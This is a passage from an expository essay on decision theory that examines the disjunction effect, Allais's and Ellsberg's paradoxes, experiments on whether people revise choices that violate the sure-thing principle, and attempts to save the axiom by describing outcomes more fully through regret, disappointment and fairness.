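In 2021, Ziano and colleagues ran close replications of both 1992 problems with 890 online participants. FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists the outcome as mixed in its database entry *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*. The effect replicated in the holiday problem but not in the gamble. In the holiday problem, the association between knowledge and choice was somewhat stronger than in the original (0.30 compared with 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1). So the result that replicates best has group figures that are easily compatible with the principle,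 while the gamble, which showed the clearest individual violations in 1992, has mostly failed to replicate.

### Whether the data call for quantum probability

Some psychologists drew a more radical conclusion from the disjunction effect, namely that human choices violate the laws of probability. The law of total probability says that

P(gamble) = P(win)·P(gamble | win) + P(loss)·P(gamble | loss).

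The right-hand side is a weighted average, so it must lie between the two conditional probabilities. If these are 69% and 59%, a figure of 36% looks impossible. Quantum theory has a version of this formula with an extra "interference" term, which can push the total outside the range, and a substantial literature now models decisions with the same mathematics. (The models do not require anything quantum to be happening in the brain.)

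Gelastopoulos and Le Mens point out that 69% is the rate at which people gamble after being told that they have won, which is different from P(gamble | win) among people who don't know the result. Uninformed winners and losers gamble at the same rate, because nothing they know distinguishes them. Both conditional probabilities are therefore 36%, as is their average, and the law of total probability holds trivially. Telling people the result changes the situation, so the informed and uninformed conditions have separate probability distributions, and no law of probability connects them.

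A defender of the quantum models could answer that the conditions were meant to be states of mind, so that "win" means the participant expects to have won. Nasu and Maruyama consider this reading for the Prisoner's Dilemma and argue that it produces a conflict with ordinary probability only if one also assumes that every participant who does not know the opponent's move is nevertheless certain of it. Real participants can be unsure. Suppose that 10% are certain that the opponent will defect, and defect 97% of the time, and that another 10% are certain that the opponent will cooperate, and defect 84% of the time. If the other 80% are unsure and defect 56% of the time, ordinary probability gives an overall defection rate of 63%.

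Nasu and Maruyama prove that a model of this kind can reproduce any three rates strictly between 0 and 100%, including any that a quantum model generates. This shows that the three rates do not require quantum probability. But a good fit is no evidence for their own model either, since it would have fitted any other such rates equally well. The model assumes, rather than explains, that unsure players defect less often than players who are certain of the other player's move, whichever it is. Broekaert and colleagues have a better argument for the quantum approach, because their model has to fit the effects of question order and stake size as well as the three basic rates. It described their data better than the two classical models they compared it with, though other classical models might do as well.

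## Whether people treat their violations as mistakes

Savage himself made Allais's choices. According to Mongin, Allais got him to make them in a conversation on the fringes of the 1952 Paris conference, using what historians believe was the famous pair of problems. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) reports that, in a version with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million, he immediately preferred A to B and D to C but then reconsidered.

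Savage laid the options out as tickets, as in the table of the previous section, and set aside tickets 12 to 100. Both choices then depended on whether he would give up an outright gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2.5 million. He thought that everyone should accept this reasoning, but that the answer was a matter of taste. He preferred to keep the gift, so he stayed with A but switched from D to C. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his first answers. Someone who preferred the 10-to-1 chance could use the same table to keep D and switch from A to B.

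Savage compares his error to that of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, which seems trifling next to the price of the car. The man then reflects that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the man is choosing both times between a car and a radio and a car and $93.85. He has given two answers to one question, whereas Allais's two problems offer different lotteries. They are the same question only for someone who has already agreed to ignore tickets 12 to 100, which is the point in dispute.

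The economist Ole Hagen raised another objection in 1972, which Mongin endorses. Since Allais stated only probabilities, D's large prize need not be on tickets 2 to 11, where Savage put it. It could equally be on tickets 91 to 100:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.5M | $0.5M | $0.5M | $0.5M |
| B | $0 | $2.5M | $0.5M | $0.5M |
| C | $0.5M | $0.5M | $0 | $0 |
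| D, rearranged | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2.5M |

The chances are the same as before, but crossing out the tickets on which the options agree no longer reduces both decisions to the same choice. So Savage's argument also needs the assumption that only the prizes and their probabilities matter, which links P2 to the independence axiom. Anyone who accepts this assumption for a drum of tickets can replace the rearranged D with the original, and the argument then works.

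Savage accepted that some people might not follow him. He wrote that anyone who maintains the conflicting preferences "after thorough deliberation" must abandon or modify the principle.

### Allais's rational person

Allais thought a prudent person could deliberate and still choose A and D, for two reasons. The first is that certainty has value, and only A offers it. The second is that chances in a lottery complement one another, so eleven chances in 100 of winning a prize may matter more to someone who will win the same prize on the other 89 than to someone who will win nothing on them.

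Mongin reconstructs the account of rationality behind this. Allais began with an abstract definition, on which a rational person has preferences that form an ordering, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and respects *stochastic dominance*. This last requirement means that she prefers one lottery to another if it gives her at least as good a chance of reaching every level of winnings and a better chance of reaching some level. The three requirements do not imply expected utility, and choosing A with D satisfies all of them.

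A defender of the independence axiom could reply that Allais had left it off his list. Allais therefore added what he called an experimental definition, which involved observing how people generally considered rational choose. On Mongin's reading, such people reflect on everything relevant, follow general rules they are prepared to defend, and do not change their minds when challenged. Allais tried this in 1952 with a questionnaire for selected correspondents and members of his Paris seminar. In the roughly 100 replies he analysed, 46% of people violated expected utility on the famous pair. He published the results only in 1979. Since he had picked many of the respondents for their standing as theorists, the figure shows little about whether people who reflect carefully side with him.

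### A test based on reflection

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a test that suits both Savage's and Allais's appeals to reflection. We show someone the choices she made, explain the axiom they violate, and ask whether she regrets them. For her, the choices were irrational if she wants to change them and rational if she is comfortable with them, even though they break the axiom.

One objection is that majority opinion cannot settle how people ought to choose. The psychologist Jonathan Baron argues that philosophical debate alone should decide this, because a standard derived from people's behaviour cannot be used to detect their biases. Another objection is that Gilboa's test would count someone as rational even if she kept her choices because she did not understand the explanation or could not be bothered to think again.

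Still, the test bears on the usual defence of the axiom. Savage told the Paris conference that his postulates were principles that "nobody would like deliberately to contravene". If many people understand the sure-thing principle and violate it anyway, this claim is false and the axiom needs a defence that does not rely on its appeal, though their persistence would not show that they are right. If nearly everyone changed their answers to fit the principle, Allais would lose his main evidence, the considered judgement of prudent people.

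Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) use the test in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They show people which of their choices conflict with expected utility, let them reconsider, and treat the revised answers as a better measure of what they want.

### The first experiments on reflection

Mongin describes four early experiments of this kind. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave 38 business executives a version of Allais's problems, framed as investments whose returns depended on a ball drawn from an urn. About 40% made the paradoxical choices. The executives then read two written answers, supposedly from other participants. One defended the axiom, and the other defended choosing A and D by appealing to certainty. The executives said which answer they preferred and why, and MacCrimmon then interviewed them. They moved towards the axiom during the interviews, but an interviewer who explains an argument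 may also pressure people to accept it.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Each of their 29 subjects made their choices, read an argument against them, and chose again. In the second round 17 of the 29 chose A and D. The choices were hypothetical, and the sample was small enough that a 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 41% to 74%. In a second experiment other subjects rated the arguments before making any choices. Their choices favoured the opposite side from their ratings, and Slovic and Tversky drew no overall conclusion.

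Herbert Moskowitz, also in 1974, let students discuss the arguments with one another between the two rounds. Their choices became more consistent with expected utility, but a significant proportion of students kept their paradoxical choices.

In 1979 MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked 19 people to rate general rules of choice from 0 to 10. In problems of Allais's type, 10 people made choices fully consistent with expected utility, but on average they rated its rules lower than a rule that favours certainty. So choices alone do not show whether someone accepts the axiom. Mongin criticises MacCrimmon and Larsson for reporting only averages, which do not show how many people chose in line with the rules they approved. He mentions a 2017 doctoral thesis by Vincent Eli that identifies such people. More of them endorsed a rule based on certainty than one based on expected utility.

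### Asking people which rules they want

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts two approaches that recent experimenters have taken. Some ask people to endorse axioms in the abstract before they make any choices, while others confront people with arguments about choices they have already made.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, took the first approach with 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates. They presented six axioms, including independence, as patterns of coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each axiom, subjects could either have it applied to a choice or make the choice themselves. They had a reason to answer honestly, because the experimenters might apply the axiom to real lotteries and pay them the result. To check that subjects were not just agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite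 of each axiom. The opposite of independence, for instance, reverses a preference whenever both lotteries are mixed with a third.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 83% of subjects adopted the independence axiom as a rule, and 14% adopted its opposite. Everyone then chose between lotteries designed to provoke violations, and 75% of those who had adopted independence broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each of them the rule and the conflicting choices side by side. Subjects could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. For independence, 34% changed their choices to fit the rule and 16% dropped it. Across all six axioms, the figures were 47% and 13%, and subjects left 37% of the conflicts as they were. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the axioms are often mistakes by the subjects' own standards, but they caution against a general verdict.

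This conclusion is less secure for independence than for some of the other axioms. Someone who changes her choices to match a rule may care about that rule, or she may just want to look consistent. The opposite axioms help to separate the two, because anyone who only wants to match her own rule should revise just as readily to fit an opposite one. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data to make this comparison. Overall, people did revise more readily to fit the standard axioms, but the difference came from two of the six, transitivity and a rule that someone who picks an option from a set of three should also pick it from a pair. There was no significant difference for independence. In a separate online experiment that Nielsen and Rehbeck ran on independence alone, subjects changed 31% of the conflicting choices to fit the axiom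 and the same share to fit its opposite.

Of the axioms in the experiment, the closest to the sure-thing principle is *branch independence*, under which replacing the common part of two lotteries with a different common part should not change the preference. While 82% of participants adopted this rule, the evidence that they revised their choices to fit it depends on the statistical method. With Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, people revised significantly more often to fit branch independence than to fit its opposite. With the method of Bayle and colleagues, which stops people with many violations from counting more than others, the difference was not significant. Both results are weak evidence because only one lottery choice tested this axiom.

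People may leave a conflict between their choices and an axiom unresolved without having rejected the axiom. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 90% of subjects adopted stochastic dominance, which even Allais included in his definition of rationality, and 85% of those subjects violated it. Yet Bayle and colleagues found no more evidence of selective revision for dominance than for independence. Hardly anyone would defend choosing a lottery with worse chances at every level of winnings, so many subjects probably failed to see what was wrong with their choices, even with the rule on the screen.

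### Repeating Slovic and Tversky's experiment with real money

Economists at the University of Osnabrück took the second approach. They repeated Slovic and Tversky's experiment online with 147 people, who earned about €13 each on average. Their screens showed prizes against tickets numbered from 1 to 100, and in both problems tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever option a person chose. People who had violated the principle read Savage's argument against doing so. People who had followed it read an argument for Allais's pattern, which is to take the safer option in the first problem and the riskier one in the second. Everyone then chose again:

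| First choices | Argument read | Then followed the principle | Then chose Allais's pattern | Then chose the reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the principle (87 people) | For Allais's pattern | 54 | 31 | 2 |
| Violated the principle (60 people) | For the principle | 32 | 19 | 9 |

The share of people who violated the principle was 41% both before and after the arguments, but the direction of the violations changed. At first, Allais's pattern and its reverse were about equally common, with no significant excess of Allais's pattern. Afterwards, 50 people chose Allais's pattern and 11 chose the reverse.

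Savage's argument persuaded at least as large a share of the people it could have moved as Allais's did. The experimenters conclude that Allais's was more persuasive, because 31 people moved from the principle to Allais's pattern and only 16 moved the other way. But far more people could have moved to Allais's pattern than away from it. The argument for that pattern persuaded 36% of the 87 people who read it. At most 42 of those who read Savage's argument had started with Allais's pattern, so at least 38% of them moved to the principle. Among all 60 violators, Savage's argument persuaded 53%.

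The 50-to-11 split also reflects which arguments people read. Nobody read a defence of the reverse pattern, and the experimenters knew of none. They acknowledge that giving arguments for only two of the three positions could produce such a split if both arguments have some force. No group answered twice without reading an argument, so we cannot tell how many people would have switched anyway. People probably did not switch to please the experimenters, since in related work at Osnabrück people who read both arguments switched about as often as those who read only the opposing one.

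### Why the conclusions differ

The two recent experiments reached seemingly contradictory conclusions, although the Osnabrück violators were, if anything, more willing to correct themselves. 53% of them came round to the principle, whereas 34% of those in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment changed their choices to fit independence. The conclusions differ mainly because the Osnabrück experimenters also challenged the people who had followed the principle, and about as many of them abandoned it as violators adopted it. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to reconsider only when their choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted, so people whose choices fitted independence never had to consider Allais's objection to it.

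The abstract presentation may matter too. The rule may look less attractive to a person once she learns that one of the coloured circles may stand for a guaranteed fortune. But an argument about a particular pair of lotteries may lead her to accept an exception that she would reject as a general policy. Gilboa's test does not specify which kind of explanation she should receive, and her answer may depend on it.

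Both experiments also rely on the assumption that the second answer is better than the first. That is reasonable if a participant has noticed something she missed the first time. But if she is still forming a preference as she reads, her second answer may reflect only the last argument she saw. The Osnabrück results fit this possibility well, because the arguments led many people to change their answers in both directions.

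### What kind of mistake it might be

People might violate the principle because they don't reason case by case and so don't notice that the options share a common part. If so, a clear layout should help. MacCrimmon's executives could see which balls gave the same return under both investments, and the Osnabrück subjects could see which tickets gave the same prize, yet about 40% of each group violated the principle. Displaying the cases is evidently not enough, but guiding people through them may work better. In Conlisk's experiment, people chose A with D much less often when he presented the options in three steps, although they chose B with C more often.

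Carelessness could also explain the violations. Slips alone give no strong reason to expect Allais's pattern more often than its reverse, and in the first round at Osnabrück the two were about equally common. But in the second round, after reading Savage's argument, most of the people who began with the reverse pattern gave it up for the principle, compared with fewer than half of those who began with Allais's pattern. The reverse pattern therefore looks largely like error, while Allais's pattern seems to be a mixture of error and conviction.

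Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity explains why people correct some violations and not others. A person can see that her choices break transitivity just by comparing three answers. To see that they break independence, she has to recognise each of two lotteries as a mixture, but Nielsen and Rehbeck displayed each mixture as a single list of prizes and probabilities. This explanation fits the results for stochastic dominance, but Bayle and colleagues did not test it directly. Their new experiment, with 451 people, covered only the rule relating choices from three options to choices from two, and confirmed that people revise towards it.

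In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people with low scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to revise their choices to fit independence. They may have made more mistakes to begin with, and may also have been more willing to go along with the rule on the screen. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Which violations are best explained as mistakes

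The mistake view is most convincing for the disjunction effect. A student who would play a second gamble after a win, and also after a loss, can discover what the principle recommends by asking herself what she would do in each case. Unlike someone who takes Allais's B, she does not give up a certain fortune, and she has no unknown odds to learn by waiting. If she refuses to play before knowing the first result, it is hard to think of a reason she would still endorse after considering both cases. But there may be little to explain, since individual violations in this gamble have mostly failed to replicate.

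Error explains only part of Allais's pattern. In the two recent experiments, between a third and a half of people who violated the axiom changed their choices to fit it. These figures may overstate how many recognised a mistake, because some people would have changed their answers anyway and others may have been deferring to a rule or an argument. Some of those who kept their choices did not follow the explanation, so not everyone in this group sided with Allais after reflection. Others can give a reason for their choices, such as the value of certainty or the disappointment of ending up with nothing.

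Ellsberg's urn is the weakest evidence for the mistake view. The revision rates above come from lotteries with stated probabilities, so they do not show how many people would change their bets on the urn. Carelessness does not explain why people would prefer the known chances in both bets. A bettor who understands the table may still prefer red to black because she doesn't know how many balls are black, and explaining the sure-thing principle to her does not tell her how many there are.

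## Keeping the axiom by describing outcomes more fully

On the richer-outcomes view, someone who chooses A and D in Allais's problem hasn't broken the sure-thing principle, because the table of tickets leaves out something she cares about. The argument has three premises:

1. Winning nothing after refusing a certain million is a different outcome from winning nothing in a long shot.
2. The chooser may reasonably care about the difference.
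3. The sure-thing principle applies only once the outcomes include everything she cares about.

Given these premises, ticket 1 yields "nothing after refusing a certain million" under B and simply "nothing" under D. P2 connects the two choices only if B and D give the same outcomes on tickets 1 to 11. Since they now differ on ticket 1, preferring A to B and D to C is consistent with the axiom.

The sample chooser picks A and D if the first of these outcomes is worth 5 less to her, which lowers B from 1.04 to 0.99, just below A. The reduction has to be large because the outcome has a probability of only 1%. It must exceed 4 to outweigh B's advantage of 0.04, and on her scale a million dollars is worth 1. The reduction must also apply only to B. If every "nothing" in the table were worth 5 less to her, she would choose A and C.

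### Regret

Regret comes from comparing what you got with what another option would have given you. Economists published two theories of it in 1982, one by David Bell and the other by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. The common-ratio choices show how such a theory works. Suppose a woman values money at face value but, when the other option would have paid more, subtracts $100 for missing out on $1,000, $1,500 for missing out on $3,000, and $2,500 for missing out on $4,000. Suppose also that each lottery has its own draw.

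| Option | Average prize | Average regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | $3,000 | 80% × $100 = $80 | $2,920 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,200 | 20% × $1,500 = $300 | $2,900 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $750 | 15% × $2,500 + 5% × $100 = $380 | $370 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | $800 | 20% × $1,500 = $300 | $500 |

She takes the certain $3,000 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second, which is the usual pattern. The 15% in the third row is the chance that her lottery loses while the other one wins (0.75 × 0.20).

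The pattern disappears if both lotteries in the second pair use the same 100 tickets, with tickets 1 to 20 winning $4,000 in one and tickets 1 to 25 winning $3,000 in the other. A 25% chance of $3,000 is then worth $730 to her and a 20% chance of $4,000 is worth $725. Each is a quarter of the corresponding value in the first pair, so she chooses the $3,000 option in both pairs.

The same thing happens in Allais's original problem, as Baccelli and Mongin (2021) show in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* If ticket 1 comes up, someone who chose B has missed the million that A would have paid, and someone who chose D has missed the million that C would have paid. Regret is the same in both cases, so it gives no reason to treat the pairs differently. Loomes and Sugden's theory yields the Allais pattern only because they assume the options depend on separate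 draws.

Many of MacCrimmon's executives made the paradoxical choices even though a single ball determined the return on both investments, which counts against regret as a general explanation.

Regret can also make preferences go round in a circle. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give an example with three lotteries, each of which pays one of three prizes with equal probability:

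- a pays 2, 4 or 9.
- b pays 1, 6 or 8.
- c pays 3, 5 or 7.

Suppose the draws are independent and someone wants only to end up with more than the other option would have paid. Then a beats b in five of the nine combinations, b beats c in five, and c beats a in five, so this person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Expected utility theory requires transitive preferences as well as the independence axiom, so a defence based on regret may keep independence but give up transitivity.

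### Utilities over what would have happened

Koch and colleagues reply that the circle comes from describing the options in too little detail. They borrow the idea of *potential outcomes* from statistics. A patient's two potential outcomes are whether he would survive with a new drug and whether he would survive without it. A doctor who gives him the drug learns only the first. A *counterfactual utility* can depend on both, so a doctor who follows the rule "do no harm" can count a death that the drug caused as worse than one it failed to prevent.

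Koch and colleagues apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to this larger space, in which a full outcome lists the decision made and what every available decision would have produced. Preferences over lotteries of full outcomes are complete, transitive, continuous and independent if and only if some counterfactual utility represents them by its expected value. The circle disappears because "a when the alternative was b" and "a when the alternative was c" are now different outcomes. The three choices that beat their alternatives can share one utility, higher than the one shared by the three that lose.

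The common-ratio choices stop violating independence for a similar reason. Adding a 75% chance of nothing to both options turns the first pair into the second, but on the larger space this addition is no longer the same for both options. With separate draws, there is a 15% chance that the $4,000 lottery wins and the $3,000 lottery loses. Someone who chose the $3,000 lottery then has nothing and a reason for regret, while someone who chose the other has $4,000. The axiom therefore does not connect the two pairs.

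To reproduce the pattern, Koch and colleagues use a formula of Bell's. If an option pays y dollars, and r dollars more than the alternative, its utility is

y + 1 − e^(−λr),

where r is negative if the alternative would have paid more, and λ controls the strength of regret. With separate draws, the formula gives the usual choices for any λ of at least 0.003. These parameters are hard to believe. At λ = 0.003, getting nothing when the other lottery paid $4,000 is as bad as losing about $163,000. The milder costs in the table above produce the same choices, so the fault lies with this formula rather than with regret.

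Independence can fail again when we *project* the preferences back onto realised outcomes, describing only what the chooser ends up with. Koch and colleagues take three lotteries for the same prize: a always wins, b wins half the time and c a quarter of the time. A chooser whose utility for a depends on whether c would have lost may value them at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.625, which puts c above b. But b offers the same chance of the prize as a mixture of one third a and two thirds c. Since a is better than c, independence requires b to be better than c. There is no conflict on the larger space, because choosing b is not the same as choosing a one third of the time and c two thirds of the time.

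The theorem therefore shows that these preferences are coherent under one description of the outcomes. It gives no reason to prefer that description or to think the concerns behind it are sensible. *Solving the Allais Paradox by Counterfactual Harm* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and Szehr, 2023) takes a related approach, starting from a causal graph of Allais's gambles.

### Disappointment

Disappointment depends on how a prize compares with what the *same* option might have paid. In another of Bell's theories, a prize is disappointing if it is smaller than the option's average prize. In Allais's francs, B pays 139 million on average and D pays 50 million, so winning nothing is much more disappointing under B than under D. Disappointment doesn't depend on whether the options share tickets, because it involves only one option.

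Baccelli and Mongin argue that a very cautious chooser, who judges each option by its worst result, would then pick A and D. This seems to be a slip, because such a chooser would pick C over D. The worst result under both is winning nothing, but that is 11 million below the average for C and 50 million below the average for D.

Disappointment can produce the pattern if we weight it by its probability. Take the sample chooser again and suppose that whenever her outcome's utility falls short of the option's expected utility, she loses a further amount equal to the shortfall:

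| Option | Expected utility | Average disappointment | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1.04 | 0.89 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 1.04 = 0.046 | 0.994 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.098 | 0.012 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135 | 0.015 |

She chooses A and D, but only narrowly. She would choose B and D if she felt disappointment 20% less strongly, and A and C if she felt it 20% more strongly. Most of the penalty on B comes from the 89% chance of winning "only" a million. Less than a quarter comes from the 1% chance of winning nothing, which is the disappointment that made the story attractive.

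Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, object that defenders of the axiom typically add a feeling in one place and ignore it everywhere else it would arise. The table supports this objection. Mongin and Baccelli also doubt that losing under B should feel worse than losing under D. They treat B and D as two-stage lotteries, each with an 11% chance of entering the same second draw for $5 million. Someone who loses the second draw has missed the same prize at the same odds in both cases, and they think she should treat the first draw as past. A defender could answer that under B she had expected to end up rich, and may still measure her loss against that expectation. This is psychologically plausible, but it means that she does not evaluate the second draw independently of the first.

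### Fairness

Feelings are not the only thing that a table of prizes can leave out. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a problem about fairness, which Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, illustrate with a hospital that has one kidney and two patients with equal need and equal rights to it. Many people think that tossing a coin is better than simply giving the kidney to either patient. In a domestic version, which Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, credits to Mark Machina (1989), a mother has one treat and two children. Call the children Ann and Bob. The mother's options include these:

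| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss | Ann gets it | Bob gets it |
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets it | Ann gets it |
| Give it to Bob | Bob gets it | Bob gets it |
| Reversed toss | Bob gets it | Ann gets it |

She prefers the toss to giving the treat to Ann. Both options give Ann the treat if the coin lands heads. If we change that shared outcome so that Bob gets the treat on heads, the toss becomes giving it to Bob, and giving it to Ann becomes a reversed toss. By P2, she should then prefer giving it to Bob to the reversed toss. But she prefers the reversed toss, which is just as fair as the original. Expected utility also can't explain her preference for tossing, since an average of two utilities is never higher than both.

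The conflict disappears if the outcomes are instead described as "Ann gets it after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it because I chose her". Suppose the treat is worth 1 whoever gets it and a fair procedure adds 0.1. The toss is then worth 1.1, and giving the treat directly to either child is worth 1.

The richer-outcomes view is much more convincing here than in Allais's problem, because the mother can say what she cares about and her reason doesn't depend on anyone feeling regret. The example is also harder to explain for some theories that leave the outcomes as described and weaken the axiom. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which lets a chooser give extra weight to an option's worse results, can never value a lottery above its best prize.

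Bradley and Stefánsson explain what makes an outcome fair, rather than just labelling it "fair". On their account, it is fair because the child who lost would have won if the coin had landed the other way. Regret has the same structure, since a person who regrets taking B thinks about what she would have had if she had taken A. Both preferences therefore depend, in their view, on how things could have gone. They call the opposite assumption, that only what actually happens matters, *ethical actualism*, and attribute it to Samuelson's argument from exclusivity. The mother's preference is a good reason to reject it.

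### Ellsberg's urn

Redescription works differently for Ellsberg's bets. Baccelli and Mongin use an urn with one red ball and two others, each of which is black or yellow. They treat the urn's composition as a separate uncertainty from the draw, so one can describe the result of a bet as the *chance of winning* under each composition. A bet on red gives a 1/3 chance whatever the composition, and a bet on black gives 0, 1/3 or 2/3.

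Suppose a bettor considers these three cases equally likely and values a chance of winning at its square root. Red is worth 0.577 to her, and black is worth only 0.465 on average. "Black or yellow" always gives a chance of 2/3, which is worth 0.816, whereas "red or yellow" gives 1/3, 2/3 or 1, worth 0.798 on average. So she makes both of Ellsberg's choices while maximising an expected value over compositions. Baccelli and Mongin consider this the most successful of the redescriptions they examine and connect it to an existing theory, second-order expected utility. It does much more than add a feeling to an outcome, because it also changes the states and replaces money with a probability of winning.

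### Whether any choice can be excused this way

Suppose someone changes her answer because the second pair of gambles is printed on blue paper. If "nothing on blue paper" is a separate outcome, she obeys the axiom too. The statistician Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that under this approach "no longer is zero the same as zero". Tversky wrote in 1975 that without constraints the theory becomes empty, as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it.

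The philosopher John Broome proposed preventing this by treating two outcomes as different if and only if a rational person could prefer one because of how they differ. The colour of the paper doesn't count as such a difference, but fairness and politeness do. In an example of politeness by the economist Amartya Sen, a guest who doesn't want to take the largest slice of cake takes the middle one when there are three, but the smaller one when there are only two.

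Broome's rule requires judgements that the axioms cannot supply, and these may depend on the setting. Koch and colleagues discuss an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil in which someone must choose between a 1/6 and a 1/7 chance of dying at Russian roulette. A counterfactual utility that counts being saved by the safer option half as much as being saved by the riskier one favours the riskier option, which is absurd. But the same numbers could apply to a judge choosing between releasing defendants and demanding cash bail, where 86% of defendants would avoid rearrest under bail and 83% if released. If the potential outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%. A judge who minds the harm that the court causes more than the harm it fails to prevent could sensibly release them.

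James Dreier, another philosopher, objects that Broome's rule excuses too many people. A woman may choose A and D out of confusion and feel no special dread of losing a guaranteed million. The rule would still let us split the outcome, because *someone* could rationally have this dread. Baccelli and Mongin agree and think that, if there has to be a rule, it should refer to the chooser's actual preferences.

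Schwarz thinks no such rule is needed. If a woman irrationally prefers one of two outcomes that she ought to regard as equal, and pays a little to get it, she is pursuing what she wants effectively. Her desire is at fault, but a theory of how goals and beliefs lead to choices should represent it like any other desire. The outcome of an act can then be the whole world that would result, including its history (much as a designer can add an artificial agent's history to its state). Schwarz accepts that this theory fits any behaviour. He argues that economists need a more restrictive theory because they want to predict what people buy, and that "utility" means different things in the two theories.

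Describing outcomes more fully resolves part of the dispute, but it weakens the defence of the axiom. If every pattern of choice obeys the sure-thing principle under some description, obeying it is no achievement, and Savage had no error to correct. Broome's rule preserves some of the principle's force, but anyone who applies it must first decide which concerns are rational. Baccelli and Mongin add that even a reasonable redescription usually saves the principle only by making it irrelevant. Once ticket 1 has different outcomes under B and D, P2 permits all four combinations of choices, including A with D. A theory that assigns definite numbers to regret or disappointment makes more specific predictions.

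### Acts that cannot exist

Savage's theorem requires a preference ordering over every act one can build by assigning outcomes to states, including acts that give the same outcome in every state. Broome calls this the *rectangular field assumption*. It is harmless when the outcomes are sums of money, but the more fully outcomes are described, the more impossible acts the chooser has to rank. For example, suppose one outcome is "nothing, when a million was very likely". An act with this outcome in every state would guarantee that the chooser gets nothing, so a million could not have been likely. Similarly, if Ann gets the treat on both heads and tails, she can't have got it "after a fair toss".

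Bradley and Stefánsson avoid the problem by using Richard Jeffrey's theory instead of Savage's. Jeffrey represents acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, which one can think of as sets of possible worlds. The *desirability* of a proposition A is the average desirability of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probability given A:

Des(A) = Σ Des(w) · P(w | A).

The chooser does not have to rank every combination of outcome and state. Bradley and Stefánsson add propositions about what would have happened, so a "world" in the formula combines the actual world with the worlds that would have been actual under other suppositions. "Ann gets the kidney, and Bob would have got it on tails" can then be more desirable than "Ann gets the kidney, and she would have got it on tails too".

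This solves the technical problem but does not keep the axiom. In Bradley and Stefánsson's theory, people with Allais's or Diamond's preferences maximise desirability without maximising expected utility, and Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality does not require maximising expected utility. Jeffrey himself agreed with Savage that the Allais choices were a mistake.

Jeffrey's framework has drawbacks too. Mongin and Baccelli point out that the mathematical theorem behind it, by Ethan Bolker, generally allows more than one combination of probabilities and desirabilities to fit the same preferences, whereas Savage's theorem yields a single probability distribution. Adding the chooser's judgements of which events are more likely can make the probabilities unique, but they then no longer come from preferences alone.

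### A feeling or an attitude to risk

The extra penalty of 5 might not measure a feeling. The online essay *On The Independence Axiom* treats the prospect of getting nothing after giving up a certain million as a reason to drop the axiom, arguing that a sensible person judges a gamble as a whole. Someone who thinks this way may give more weight to bad results without expecting to suffer more after losing under B than after losing under D.

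The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that expected utility theory can also represent a chooser who follows Buchak's theory. As Buchak explains in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Pettigrew works out how much each outcome contributes to the value of an option for this chooser, then divides that contribution by the outcome's probability. The result is the utility of that outcome *in that option*. By construction, the expected utility of each option equals the value that Buchak's theory assigns to it.

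Buchak replies with an example in which an option has a 30% chance of an outcome worth 3, a 30% chance of outcomes worth 5 and a 40% chance of one worth 6. Her risk-averse chooser values the option at 4.14, below its expected utility of 4.8. Pettigrew's method changes the three utilities to 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4. Their probability-weighted average is 4.14, but the best outcome now has the lowest utility.

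The new utilities also depend on where the scale starts. Subtracting 3 from each of the original numbers should make no difference, and it does not change any of her choices. But the method then gives 0, 2.2 and 1.2, which puts the best outcome above the worst but below the middle one. Subtracting 5 gives −3.4, 0 and 0.4, which puts the best outcome first. Buchak concludes that such numbers mix the value of an outcome with the chooser's attitude to risk, so they do not measure how much she values anything.

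Buchak's argument is convincing against this construction, but it doesn't show that attitudes to risk are always separate from desires. Stefánsson and Bradley, in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, object to theories that imply they are. Some people care about risk itself. A cautious parent, for example, might prefer not to have gambled with the family's savings even if the gamble paid off. For that parent, "rich after risking everything" is a worse outcome than "rich", and the richer-outcomes view describes her preferences correctly.

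### How to tell a real concern from an invented one

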